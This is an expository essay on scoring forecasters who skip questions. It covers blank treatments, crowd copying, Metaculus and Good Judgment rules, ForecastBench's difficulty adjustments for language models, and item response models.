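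*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that might identify skilled forecasters. One is the rate at which a person skips impossible questions, which the paper credits to a 2022 study by Bennett and Steyvers. Another is the number of questions a person answers, a measure of engagement. Atanasov and Himmelstein stress that the relationships they examine are correlations, which can help an organiser find good forecasters but won't necessarily help anyone forecast better.

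The share of impossible questions a participant skips is informative only when compared with the share of other questions they skip. A bored participant who skips everything will skip all the impossible questions too, and so will seem to know their own limits well. Someone who skips 80% of the impossible questions and 20% of the others has shown more judgement than someone who skips 80% of both.

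Forecasting also has no exact equivalent of an impossible question, such as what the capital of an invented country is, where naming any city is a mistake. An event that nobody can predict still either happens or doesn't, and a forecaster can reasonably give it a probability, such as 50% for a coin landing heads.

### Does a wider choice improve accuracy?

Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, studied question choice using real forecasting questions. They recruited inexperienced forecasters online and used 25 questions that would resolve within six weeks, on topics such as the price of gold, the Russian government's approval rating and civilian deaths in Syria. Each participant received $8, and the most accurate 10% shared a $500 bonus, which gave participants a reason to prefer easy questions.

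In the first experiment, 307 people ranked the questions by how much they wanted to forecast them, and everyone then received their top three. The researchers told half of them that these were their top choices and told the other half that the computer had picked the questions at random. Believing that they had a choice had no detectable effect on people's Brier scores (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations), enjoyment or motivation.

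In the second experiment, Widmer and colleagues gave each of 270 people a list of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25 questions and had them forecast three. People with only three questions had to forecast them all, but those with longer lists could look for the easiest. If people had succeeded in picking easy questions, those with longer lists should have had better Brier scores. The researchers found no such trend.

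Everyone answered exactly three questions, so a lack of time could not make some people answer fewer than others. Participants who chose their questions from all 25 rated their prior knowledge of the topics at 2.12 on average, compared with 1.55 for those who had no choice. They seem to have picked familiar questions, but this did not lead to noticeably better forecasts, so either they weren't looking for easy questions or they couldn't identify them.

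These experiments could have missed a small effect, since Widmer and colleagues designed them to detect small-to-medium or medium ones. The participants were also novices, tested in a single session of about an hour. An experienced forecaster who knows how the Brier score works would find it much easier to spot a question with a probability near 0% or 100%. The results count against the idea that people given a choice will automatically favor easy questions, but they don't rule out deliberate selection by experts.

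### The case for letting people choose

Letting people choose their questions can bring out knowledge that the organiser is unaware of. Widmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bennett and colleagues in which some participants chose which general-knowledge questions to answer and others answered questions that the researchers assigned. The combined answers of those who chose were more accurate. Someone who knows a lot about football and nothing about opera can answer the football questions without adding guesses to the opera ones.

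This depends on people knowing what they know, which may be harder for forecasts. As Widmer and colleagues point out, a general-knowledge question already has an answer, which a person can try to remember. A forecaster has to judge how well they can predict something that hasn't happened yet. In unpublished work they mention, participants could not tell which of their revised forecasts were accurate.

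Choosing which questions to answer also saves effort. Ackerman notes that people working through a series of problems usually spend the most time on the hardest ones, where they are least likely to succeed. Giving up early on those leaves more time for problems they can solve.

In Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work improves the forecast. He warns against "clocklike" questions, which a simple rule of thumb can get nearly right, and "cloud-like" ones, which even sophisticated statistical models can't penetrate. Someone protecting a plain average score would also avoid the cloud-like questions, but would answer as many clocklike ones as possible. Whether forecasters avoid very easy questions is therefore better evidence of their motive than whether they avoid very hard ones.

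The drawback of following this advice is clearest when a decision depends on a single forecast. A government that wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold gets no help from a forecaster who decides the question is too hard to predict and forecasts an election instead. In a large crowd, one person's refusal matters less, because others can answer the question. But if everyone follows the advice, the hardest questions may attract too few forecasts.

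Relative scoring fits Tetlock's advice well because it encourages forecasters to choose questions where they can improve most on the crowd. Under a plain average score, forecasters who follow the advice will look worse than those who choose easy questions.

Organisers could also combine choice with assignment. Widmer and colleagues suggest first giving each forecaster questions on a wide range of topics, then assigning more questions on the topics where they do well. Forecasters who prove good at judging their own strengths could have more freedom to choose. Strict assignment might still drive volunteers away. In the second experiment, people with no choice rated their enjoyment of the task 3.47 on average, compared with 4.04 for those who chose from 15 questions. Widmer and colleagues caution that even small differences in enjoyment could affect who stays in a months-long tournament.

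## What should an unanswered question be worth?

Suppose a tournament awards c − B points for each answer and zero for a blank, where B is the forecaster's Brier score on the question and c is a fixed number. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p, and reports p, expects c − p(1 − p) points for answering. Since c doesn't depend on the report, p is still the best report. But answering beats leaving a blank only if p(1 − p) is less than c.

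If c is 0.25, the forecaster expects to gain by answering any question unless p is exactly 50%, when answering and leaving it blank have the same expected score. If c is 0.09, they expect to gain only when p is below 10% or above 90%, and should leave the rest blank. Both versions are strictly proper for the people who answer.

Giving c − B points for an answer and 0 for a blank, where B is the answer's Brier score, produces the same ranking as giving the blank a Brier score of c. So by choosing c, organisers decide how good a forecast a blank counts as. If c is 0.25, a blank counts as a forecast of 50%. If c is 0.09, a blank on a coin flip scores the same as an honest forecast of a 10% event does on average.

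The constant can differ from question to question. It can also depend on the outcome or on other people's forecasts, provided the forecaster can't influence it. A platform can therefore score people against a crowd without giving them a reason to misreport.

If forecasters are instead ranked by their plain average over answered questions, no choice of c can make anyone answer more, because adding 0.25, for example, to every score raises everyone's average by 0.25 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Skipping a question has the same effect as scoring it at the forecaster's own average. In effect, each forecaster has a personal c, which gets stricter as their record improves.

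The table shows how each treatment of blanks affects the ten-question example, in which the picker answers only the five easy questions. The assumed crowd forecasts are 5% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones.

| Treatment of blanks | Answers everything | Picker | Better-informed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score over answered questions (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.0475 | 0.124 |
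| The same, but everyone must answer at least eight (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Sum of 0.25 − Brier, blanks at 0 (higher is better) | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Average of 0.25 − Brier, times coverage (higher is better) | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.126 |
| Sum of the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, blanks at 0 (higher is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average Brier score, blanks filled with the crowd's score (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
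| All ten questions compulsory (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.124 |

### Adding up points

When the platform adds up 0.25 − Brier score for each answer, the picker drops from first place to last. Each 40% question is worth an average of 0.01 points to someone who knows only that probability, and 0.05 to the rival, who knows whether the chance is really 20% or 60%.

This depends on c being high enough. If c were 0.09, even a 20% event would have an expected score of −0.07, so the rival would skip all five hard questions too. All three forecasters would finish with about 0.21 points if they chose sensibly, and the rival would gain no points from the extra information.

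The sum gives nobody a reason to skip a question, but it still awards far more points for easy questions than for hard ones. An honest answer to a 5% question earns 0.2025 points on average, twenty times as much as an answer to a 40% question. Finding out whether a 40% question is really 20% or 60% adds 0.04 points and could take hours of research. Answering another 5% question takes a few seconds and adds five times as much. On a platform with thousands of open questions, the best strategy is therefore to answer many easy ones quickly.

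The log score has the same problem. On Metaculus's Baseline score, which has a maximum of 100, an honest forecaster expects about 71 points from a question with a 5% chance of resolving yes and about 3 from one with a 40% chance.

Some scoring systems multiply a forecaster's average by their coverage. This looks like a separate correction, but if someone answers n of N questions and earns a total of T points, then

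average × coverage = (T/n) × (n/N) = T/N.

N is the same for everyone, so the formula gives the same ranking as the sum. The formula works only if 0 is a sensible score for a blank, which rules out raw Brier scores.

### Giving blanks the group's score

Participants in the Good Judgment Project have sometimes described the score it gave them for skipped questions as the group's median, but the project's own papers describe an average. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, specify the mean Brier score of all the active forecasters in the same experimental condition. (The project did use medians for team scores, which may explain the confusion.)

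The project scored forecasters on every day that a question was open, carrying their latest forecast forward. Those who joined a question late received the group's mean score for the days they had missed. They therefore gained no advantage by waiting for a question to get easier, because their scores still included the hard early days.

Filling each blank with the group's mean score on that question, m, ranks forecasters the same way as adding up their scores relative to the group and counting blanks as zero. A forecaster who skips a question gets m, and one who answers it gets their own score B, which equals m + (B − m). Everyone gets the m, so forecasters' totals differ only because of B − m on the questions they answered.

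Someone who beats the group by an average of 0.10 on 25 of 114 questions improves their average over all 114 by 0.022 compared with answering nothing. Someone who beats it by an average of only 0.05 on 95 questions improves theirs by 0.042, so they finish well ahead even though their advantage per answer is half as large.

This affected more than the leaderboard, because the project invited the top 2% in each condition to work together the following season in elite teams of "superforecasters". *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that superforecasters answered 95 questions on average in the second year, against 61 for members of ordinary teams. Some of that gap could come from the selection rule, which favoured people who gave many good answers, and some from the excitement of joining an elite team.

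In their later study of the same tournament, Mellers and colleagues left out the filled-in scores because including them would have reduced the differences between individuals. A forecaster who made a few very accurate forecasts could therefore look excellent in the research data but mediocre on the leaderboard.

Leaving a question blank is more or less attractive depending on whether the organiser fills blanks with the group's mean score or its median score. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, four people in a group say 20% and a fifth says 90%. The group's expected mean Brier score is 0.258, because the fifth person's error raises it, while the expected median is 0.16. A newcomer who also believes the chance is 20% expects to score 0.16 by answering. That is 0.098 better than a blank filled with the mean, and the same as a blank filled with the median.

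A contest on infectious diseases did use the median. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes how 562 volunteers competed over 15 months on 61 questions about 19 diseases. Each day, forecasters gained points on a question if they beat the median score and lost points if they did worse. They received the median score for any day before their first forecast. Sell and colleagues point out that this gave people a reason to start forecasting as soon as they thought they could beat most of the others.

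### Copying the crowd

Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 4 concerns a relative score equal to the forecaster's Brier score minus the average of everyone's Brier scores. It states that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should report the crowd's average forecast instead of leaving a blank.

Write a for the average forecast and v for the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from a. The proof then has three steps:

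1. Whatever the outcome y, the crowd's average Brier score is (a − y)² + v.
2. A forecaster who reports a scores (a − y)².
3. The copier therefore beats the crowd's average score by v, whether or not the event happens. A blank earns 0, so copying is better unless everyone agrees.

For example, five people say 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, which average to 40%. If the event happens, their average Brier score is 0.38, and the copier, who also says 40%, gets 0.36. If it doesn't, they average 0.18 and the copier gets 0.16. The copier gains 0.02 either way. If opinions were spread this way on each of the five hard questions in the ten-question example, repeating the average would earn 0.10 points in total, while the rival would earn 0.30 from real information.

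Scoring against the median removes this guaranteed gain. On a yes/no question, forecasts closer to the outcome always score better, so the median forecast gets the median score. Copying the median forecast therefore earns no more than leaving the question blank.

Metaculus compares forecasters with the average of other people's scores but displays a median forecast, weighted towards recent predictions, so copying the displayed forecast can lose points. For example, if three people say 40%, 40% and 90% and the event happens, the median forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the three people's average score of 0.24. But Metaculus finds that its crowd forecast does better than most forecasters over many questions, and it acknowledges that people could get decent scores by copying it.

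The disease contest shows how well this strategy can work. Sell and colleagues showed participants the simple average of the most recent 30% of forecasts on a question, but only after they had made their first forecast on it. The typical participant's forecasts were about as accurate as giving every outcome the same probability. Only three participants were more accurate than the displayed average.

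Copying can also slow the crowd forecast's response to news. Suppose 50 people have forecast 30%, and news leads 20 of them to change to 80%. The average rises to 50%. If another 50 people had copied the original 30% and never returned, it would rise only to 40%. Sempere and Lawsen argue that people who copy forecasts to collect points are unlikely to update them often. They are less worried about newcomers who start near the crowd's forecast and adjust it slightly, since this can improve the crowd's accuracy and gives the newcomers a lot of practice.

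The Good Judgment Project's rule would also have rewarded copying the average. In the first year, some of its forecasters worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, so they could have copied on every question. Yet across the project, participants answered only 48 of the 85 questions on average. Perhaps they did not notice the opportunity, or did not think a slightly higher leaderboard place was worth the effort.

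### Minimum counts and compulsory questions

Many organisers keep the plain average but exclude anyone who has answered too few questions. A minimum limits how selectively forecasters can pick easy questions, but it has to be very high to stop the tactic from working. In the ten-question example, the picker could meet a minimum of eight by adding three hard questions and still rank above the better-informed rival. The rival leads only if the minimum is nine.

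A minimum also makes the ranking depend on the number the organiser chooses. In an essay on its 2023 redesign, Metaculus describes trying to rank people by their average Peer score. (On each question, the Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. If an event happens and three people had said 80%, 60% and 40%, their Peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55.) Without a minimum, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40, and when Metaculus changed the minimum, the winners changed too.

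Forecasters protecting their averages would stop answering soon after reaching the minimum. But luck alone could produce the same pattern, because extreme averages are more common among people with fewer answers. Luck typically shifts an average over 30 questions twice as much as an average over 120.

Metaculus replaced the threshold with a rule that averages each forecaster's score over at least 40 questions. If someone has answered fewer, the missing questions count as 0. A forecaster who averages +30 over ten questions therefore ends up with +7.5, behind someone who averages +10 over 40.

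Up to the fortieth question, forecasters improve their ranking by answering whenever they expect a positive Peer score. After that, the plain average applies again. Metaculus acknowledged that this could discourage people from answering some questions and suggested two possible improvements.

The first was to let people decide, before their first prediction on a question, whether that question would count towards their average. They could then contribute forecasts without risking their ranking. But the ranking would become even more selective, because everyone could count only the questions they expected to do best on.

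The second idea was to weight each question by how long the forecaster had a prediction standing. Suppose someone with an average of +20 over 40 questions joins another halfway through and scores +20 for the rest of it. Because the first half counts as 0, they score +10 on that question, which lowers their average. If the question counted as half a question, their average would stay at +20. Weighting would be fairer to people who discover a question late, but it would also remove the penalty for waiting.

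Researchers face the same choice when they analyse old tournaments. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues studied forecasters' written reasoning in the Good Judgment Project's data in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). To compare individuals, they required at least ten questions in a season, each with an explanation of at least ten words. Of the 3,533 season-long records, 1,770 qualified. They committed to this minimum before running the analysis, so they could not adjust it to get a better result.

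Organisers can avoid the problem by making every question compulsory. Everyone then answers the same set, so average Brier scores are directly comparable. This is equivalent to setting the constant c so that a blank scores worse than any answer, even a careless guess.

Requiring an answer to every question is practical when a contest is short and everyone forecasts at the same time. The rule is harder to enforce on volunteers over several months, because they can leave. If the people who dislike the hard questions drop out, the organiser has to decide how to score the questions they didn't answer. Those who stay can meet the requirement by copying the crowd or saying 50%.

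### The argument over Metaculus points

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people mainly by "points", which rewarded them partly for beating chance and partly for beating other forecasters. The total grew with every successful prediction, and on many questions a forecaster could gain points whatever the outcome.

In the simple formula, this is like setting c above 0.25. If c were 0.30, a forecast of 50% would earn 0.05 points whatever the outcome. Someone who entered 50% on a thousand questions would earn 50 points, while a perfect forecast on a single question would earn 0.30.

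Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes the resulting dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had considered using Metaculus forecasts in his weekly coronavirus updates, but the scoring system put him off. He and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the rule was proper but objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to predict and how hard to work on each prediction. A person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than someone who researched one question for an hour. On PredictIt, a real-money prediction market, people profit only if they know better than the other traders.

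Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it made sense to award a few points for each one. Accurate predictions still earned many more points than careless ones. People who wanted easy points would do best by copying the existing forecast, which would leave it unchanged. The copying would make the forecast look more certain than it was, because so many people would seem to agree, and Metaculus was working on that problem.

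The reply is persuasive for a single moment, but it doesn't address Sempere and Lawsen's concern that old copied forecasts slow the response to news. It also concedes that points measured activity as well as skill. Lawsen, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, thought someone could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's forecast without thinking. He and Sempere also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked users had done worse than the community's forecast on the average question.

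In 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two rankings. Baseline Accuracy adds up a forecaster's Baseline scores. The average Baseline score was +13 on yes/no questions resolved by November 2023, so people who answer more questions can still usually expect a higher total. Peer Accuracy is meant for people who research fewer questions in depth, and ranks them by their mean Peer score. Across all forecasters, the average Peer score is always 0.

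### How Metaculus tournaments pay for coverage

Metaculus tournaments offer prize money, so the treatment of blanks matters more there. The formula introduced in 2021 gave each forecaster a "take":

take = coverage × e^score.

A forecaster's score was the sum of their relative log scores, which compared their probability for the actual outcome with the crowd's median. Each person's share of the prize money was their take divided by the sum of everyone's takes. An unanswered question added 0 to the score, the same as matching the median, but it reduced coverage.

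Metaculus based the formula on the Kelly rule for deciding how much to bet. Each forecaster in effect starts with an amount of money equal to their coverage, and each question multiplies it. Someone who says 60% when the median is 50% multiplies their money by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. Honest reporting maximises the expected logarithm of the take, but not the expected take. If the forecaster believes 60%, an honest report multiplies their money by 1.04 on average, while a report of 99% multiplies it by about 1.20. The formula therefore encourages honesty only in people who are as cautious about losing money as the Kelly rule assumes.

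Metaculus (2022) identified a different weakness, which is that a simple program could win prize money by copying the median on every question. It would have a score of 0 and full coverage, for a take of 1. Few people beat the median consistently, and in one tournament, Trade Signal, the program would have finished first and won about 15% of the prize money while contributing no information. Ten copies of the program would have won about 64%.

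In November 2021 Metaculus started hiding the crowd's median forecast at the start of each tournament question. It could also count coverage only during this hidden period. A program that waited to copy the median would then have no coverage and win nothing. In Metaculus's worked example, with three forecasters and a $1,000 prize, the program won $68 if coverage counted throughout the question and $0 if it counted only during the hidden period.

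A better program could forecast 50% while the median was hidden and copy the median afterwards. Metaculus tested this on data from two tournaments and found that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put the program in the bottom half of the rankings. Metaculus chose not to hide the median for longer because it also wanted to give the public accurate forecasts.

The old tournament score also discouraged people from taking part. According to Metaculus, most forecasters did worse than the median and so had negative scores, which many found demoralising. In terms of c, a blank counted as a forecast most people could not match. The Peer score sets a lower standard, because it compares each person with the average of everyone else's scores. Metaculus credits Sempere with first suggesting the idea.

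Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, with 0 for questions they skip. Each entrant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and entrants with negative sums get nothing. Someone who averages +10 over 20 questions has a sum of 200 and gets four times as much money as someone who averages +10 over only ten of them, whose sum is 100.

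Squaring gives people a stronger reason to answer every question on which they expect to beat the others, but it also rewards luck. The expected value of a squared total is the square of the expected total plus the variance. Suppose a forecaster expects +5 per question, with a standard deviation of 50. Over 25 independent questions, the variance is four times the squared expected total, so someone who wants more prize money might gain by making riskier forecasts. Over 400 questions, it is a quarter of the squared expected total. Metaculus accordingly describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others.

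Forecasters can still expect to gain a little by copying the crowd's forecast once it becomes visible. By default, Metaculus hides it for only two or three days on most questions, though it can stay hidden for weeks in some tournaments.

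## How can reporters who answered different questions be compared?

A rule about unanswered questions works best when the organiser announces it before the contest. Researchers who study an old tournament, or who compare a language model tested in 2024 with one tested in 2026, have to use whatever answers exist. They can adjust each score for the difficulty of its question, using anything from simple subtraction to a statistical model of ability. All these methods depend on an assumption about the missing answers.

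### Standardising within each question

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied whether skilled forecasters explain their predictions differently from unskilled ones. Their data came from Good Judgment Open, where users choose their own questions, so they standardised the Brier scores before ranking people:

standardised score = (forecaster's Brier score − mean Brier score on the question) / standard deviation of the Brier scores on the question.

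The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on a question with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets a standardised score of −1. So does one who scores 0.03 on an easier question with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. For long-running questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein give a version that averages each person's daily scores before standardising them.

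Dividing by the standard deviation stops questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the average, but it also removes the guarantee that honest forecasts get the best expected score. Suppose a large crowd splits equally between forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the event happens, the standard deviation of the Brier scores is 0.131. If it doesn't, the standard deviation is 0.033, so every difference from the mean counts about four times as much. A forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected standardised score by reporting about 6%. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this problem.

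Standardising also ignores who else answered. Suppose two equally good newcomers answer equally hard questions and each score 0.15. The one who answered alongside experts, who average 0.10, looks worse than average, while the one who answered alongside beginners, who average 0.20, looks better. To treat the newcomers equally, the adjustment has to estimate how good the other people were.

### Fitting reporter and question effects together

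A two-way model estimates both at once. It describes each score as

score = overall average + reporter effect + question effect + remainder,

and chooses the effects that make the squared remainders as small as possible in total. Here is a small example with Brier scores, in which Ben skips the third question:

| Reporter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
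| Ann | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Ben | 0.09 | 0.25 | no answer | 0.17 |

Ben has the better plain average, although Ann beat him on both questions they shared, by 0.05 and 0.09. With only two reporters, the fitted gap between them is the average of those differences, 0.07. Question 3 doesn't affect the gap, because only Ann answered it and its question effect can fit her score exactly. The model predicts that Ben would have scored 0.49 + 0.07 = 0.56 on it. With that prediction included, Ann averages 0.23 over all three questions and Ben 0.30, so Ann now ranks ahead.

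The model can compare two reporters who share no questions if other reporters connect them. If Ann beats Ben by 0.07 on the questions they share, and Ben beats Cleo by 0.02 on a different set, Ann's estimated lead over Cleo is 0.09. Errors accumulate along the chain. Four independent comparisons with a typical error of 0.01 each give a combined error of about 0.02.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

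ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Every two weeks it gives language models 500 new questions about real events. Half are "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A group of superforecasters answered one set in July 2024, but newer models have answered later sets.

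Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the benchmark switched from plain Brier scores to difficulty-adjusted ones for this reason. In their results, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The two had no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on models that linked them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism of later comparisons, calling them extrapolated and not head-to-head. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result.)

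ForecastBench uses a different method for each half of its questions. For dataset questions, it fits a two-way model. For market questions on its main leaderboard, which allows models to use tools, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line* and found that a second leaderboard, for models without tools, uses a two-way model for market questions too. A model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear, and ForecastBench fills in any missing forecasts as 50%.

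Filling blanks with 50% would be a poor remedy without the coverage requirement. In the small example, it would give Ben 0.25 on question 3 and an average of 0.197, putting him back ahead of Ann. With at most 5% of the answers missing, the fill could make a model's average look at most 0.0375 too good or 0.0125 too bad, even if the true scores on those questions could be anything from 0 to 1. The first figure is larger than the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, but the error would be that large only if the model would have been certain and wrong on every question it left blank.

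Subtracting the market's score allows comparisons between reporters who aren't linked by a chain of shared questions, because each is measured against the market on the questions they answered. The subtraction would make no difference if the benchmark also fitted question effects. Vaticinus Research (2026) prove in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that a question effect absorbs anything subtracted equally from everyone's score on that question. In the small example, taking 0.10 off both scores on question 1 would still leave Ann 0.05 ahead there. Without question effects, the choice of what to subtract matters, because the market's score alone has to represent the question's difficulty.

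A reporter's expected advantage over the market can vary from question to question. Someone who always says 50% matches a market price of 50%, but is expected to score 0.2025 worse than a market that correctly says 5%. That person looks much better if most of their questions have probabilities near 50%. Across 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that the average entrant did best relative to the market where its price was closest to 50%, though this pattern was much weaker among the strongest entrants. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their advantage over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so measuring them against the market seems to have been fair in this respect.

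The Forecasting Research Institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. According to Dominus, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for difficulty-adjusted scores, 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. This is good evidence that adjustment helps, although a simulation can only include the kinds of selection its designers thought of.

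ForecastBench now displays a Brier Index, which readers can use to compare reporters on the same day but not across different days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the index because Brier scores are hard to understand. For market questions, the calculation adds the market's average Brier score to the reporter's adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and the market's average was 0.0769, giving an index of 75.6. Four months earlier their index had been 80.3. None of their forecasts had changed, but the market's average score had got worse as new questions resolved.

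### Item response models

The two-way model assumes that a better reporter gains the same amount on every question. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school tests, relax this assumption. The simplest, the Rasch model, assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Fuller versions also estimate how well each question distinguishes strong students from weak ones.

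Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted this approach to forecasts. They take the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened and convert it to an unlimited scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the model is

forecast = easiness of the question + (usefulness of ability on the question × forecaster's ability) + remainder.

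Suppose a question has an easiness of 0.5 and a usefulness of 0.8. A forecaster with an ability of 1 typically gives the actual outcome a probability of 90%, while one with an ability of −1 gives it 38%. If the usefulness is only 0.1, they give 73% and 66%, so their forecasts are weak evidence of who is better. Schuler and colleagues suggest that forecasts of annual industry sales might distinguish forecasters better than forecasts of the oil price, where skill helps less.

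The model also lets questions become easier as their end approaches, so a bad forecast made months ahead lowers the ability estimate less than the same forecast made on the last day. This partly corrects for the advantage of joining late.

Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to 241 people from the Good Judgment Project who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions. They hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The full model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts, compared with 15% for a model with only question effects and 5% for one with only forecaster effects. Forecasts therefore depended more on the question than on the forecaster.

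They also tested how stable the estimates were for people with only ten forecasts. Ability estimated from those ten correlated at 0.73 with ability estimated from 66 later forecasts, compared with 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for plain ones. Each measure was compared with its own later value, so the test shows that the ability estimates are more consistent, but not that they better identify people who will have good Brier scores.

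Estimated ability and the average Brier score can rank forecasters quite differently. The rank correlation between them was only −0.43 (negative because lower Brier scores are better). The forecaster with the highest estimated ability often gave extreme probabilities, and the model penalised extreme mistakes only lightly.

Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate is not proper. To see how much this matters, write z(r) for the converted value of a probability r, and suppose that a question counts equally whichever way it resolves. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r expects to add

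p × z(r) + (1 − p) × z(1 − r) = (2p − 1) × z(r)

to their ability estimate, because z(1 − r) = −z(r). If p is above 50%, this keeps growing as r approaches 100%. Someone who believes 60% expects to add 0.05 by saying so and 0.47 by saying 99%. The model is therefore useful for analysing forecasts that people made under another scoring rule, but a leaderboard based on it would encourage exaggeration. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a different approach, building the item response model on proper scoring rules.

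### Treating the choice of questions as data

An ordinary item response model uses only the forecasts people made. Merkle and colleagues outline how a second equation could predict whether each person answers each question. Each forecaster then has a propensity to answer as well as an ability. The propensity also appears in the equation for the forecasts, so the fitted model can show whether people who answer more questions tend to forecast better or worse.

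The extended model in Merkle and colleagues' 2017 study could use the number of questions a person answered as evidence of ability, because the better forecasters answered more questions. If two people made equally good forecasts but one answered 150 questions and the other 20, the model would tend to rate the first more highly.

They suggest that such a model could give people a new incentive to take part. It might also weaken the pattern it relies on. If people knew that answering more questions would raise their rating, less skilled forecasters could answer more too, perhaps by copying the crowd, and the number of answers would be a weaker sign of skill.

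### When people answer only what they know

The adjustments estimate how hard each question was, so they can correct for skipping hard questions, but not for skipping questions on which a particular person would have done unusually badly. They assume that, once the model has accounted for the reporter and the question, whether someone answered is unrelated to how well they would have done. Statisticians call this kind of condition "missing at random".

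Suppose a football expert faces ten questions. She would beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.10 on the three about football and do 0.05 worse on the other seven. Over all ten, she would do 0.005 worse than the crowd on average. If she answers only the football questions, every adjustment for difficulty puts her 0.10 ahead, which is correct for football but not for the whole set.

The same thing can happen in item response models that assume one general forecasting skill. Schuler and colleagues point out that knowledge of the car industry may not help with finance. If the same skill applied to every subject, it would matter much less which questions each person answered. A response propensity doesn't solve this either, because it describes how often a person answers, not which subjects they know.

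Merkle and colleagues thought their full data probably did not meet the missing-at-random condition, which is partly why they studied only 241 of the tournament's 1,593 participants. This nearly eliminated the missing answers, but the remaining people were unusually committed, and the researchers expected the results to change if they included everyone else.

### Common questions, random assignment and bounds

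The most direct remedy is to have everyone answer some of the same questions. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving new forecasters a set of practice questions that everyone else has answered. The organiser can then compare each person's results on these compulsory questions with their results on the ones they chose. The football expert would do much worse on the compulsory set, which would show how selective she had been.

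Analysts can also compare reporters only on the questions they all answered. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to comparing forecasting models, lists this filtering alongside filling in missing scores, and recommends first looking at which forecasts are missing. Filtering removes differences in question difficulty, but the shared questions still depend on what the reporters chose to answer. If two football experts answer only football questions, their shared set shows only who is better at forecasting football.

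Randomly assigning questions takes less work than making everyone answer all of them. If an organiser has 60 questions and randomly assigns 20 to each person, the other 40 are missing by chance and not because of what the person knows, so only refusals within the assigned 20 can bias the comparison. Random assignment is easier with language models than with volunteers, who can leave.

When the data already exist, analysts can calculate how good or bad the missing answers must be to change the result. In the small example, Ann's scores add up to 0.69 and Ben's to 0.34. Ben would stay ahead over all three questions if he had scored below 0.35 on the third, which requires giving the actual outcome a probability of at least 41%. Ann gave it 30%, and the two-way model predicts about 25% for Ben. The ranking would be uncertain if question 3 was about Ben's own profession, because 41% might then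 be plausible, but Ann's lead would be more convincing if he had no special knowledge of it.

### When the evaluator chooses the questions

Scores can mislead even when everyone answers the same questions, if the evaluator selected those questions using information the reporters lacked. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) show how this happens. They ask language models about simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv. They pause a game and replay it from that point 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which something happens closely estimates its true probability. They can then score a forecast by its squared distance from that probability, so the score doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome.

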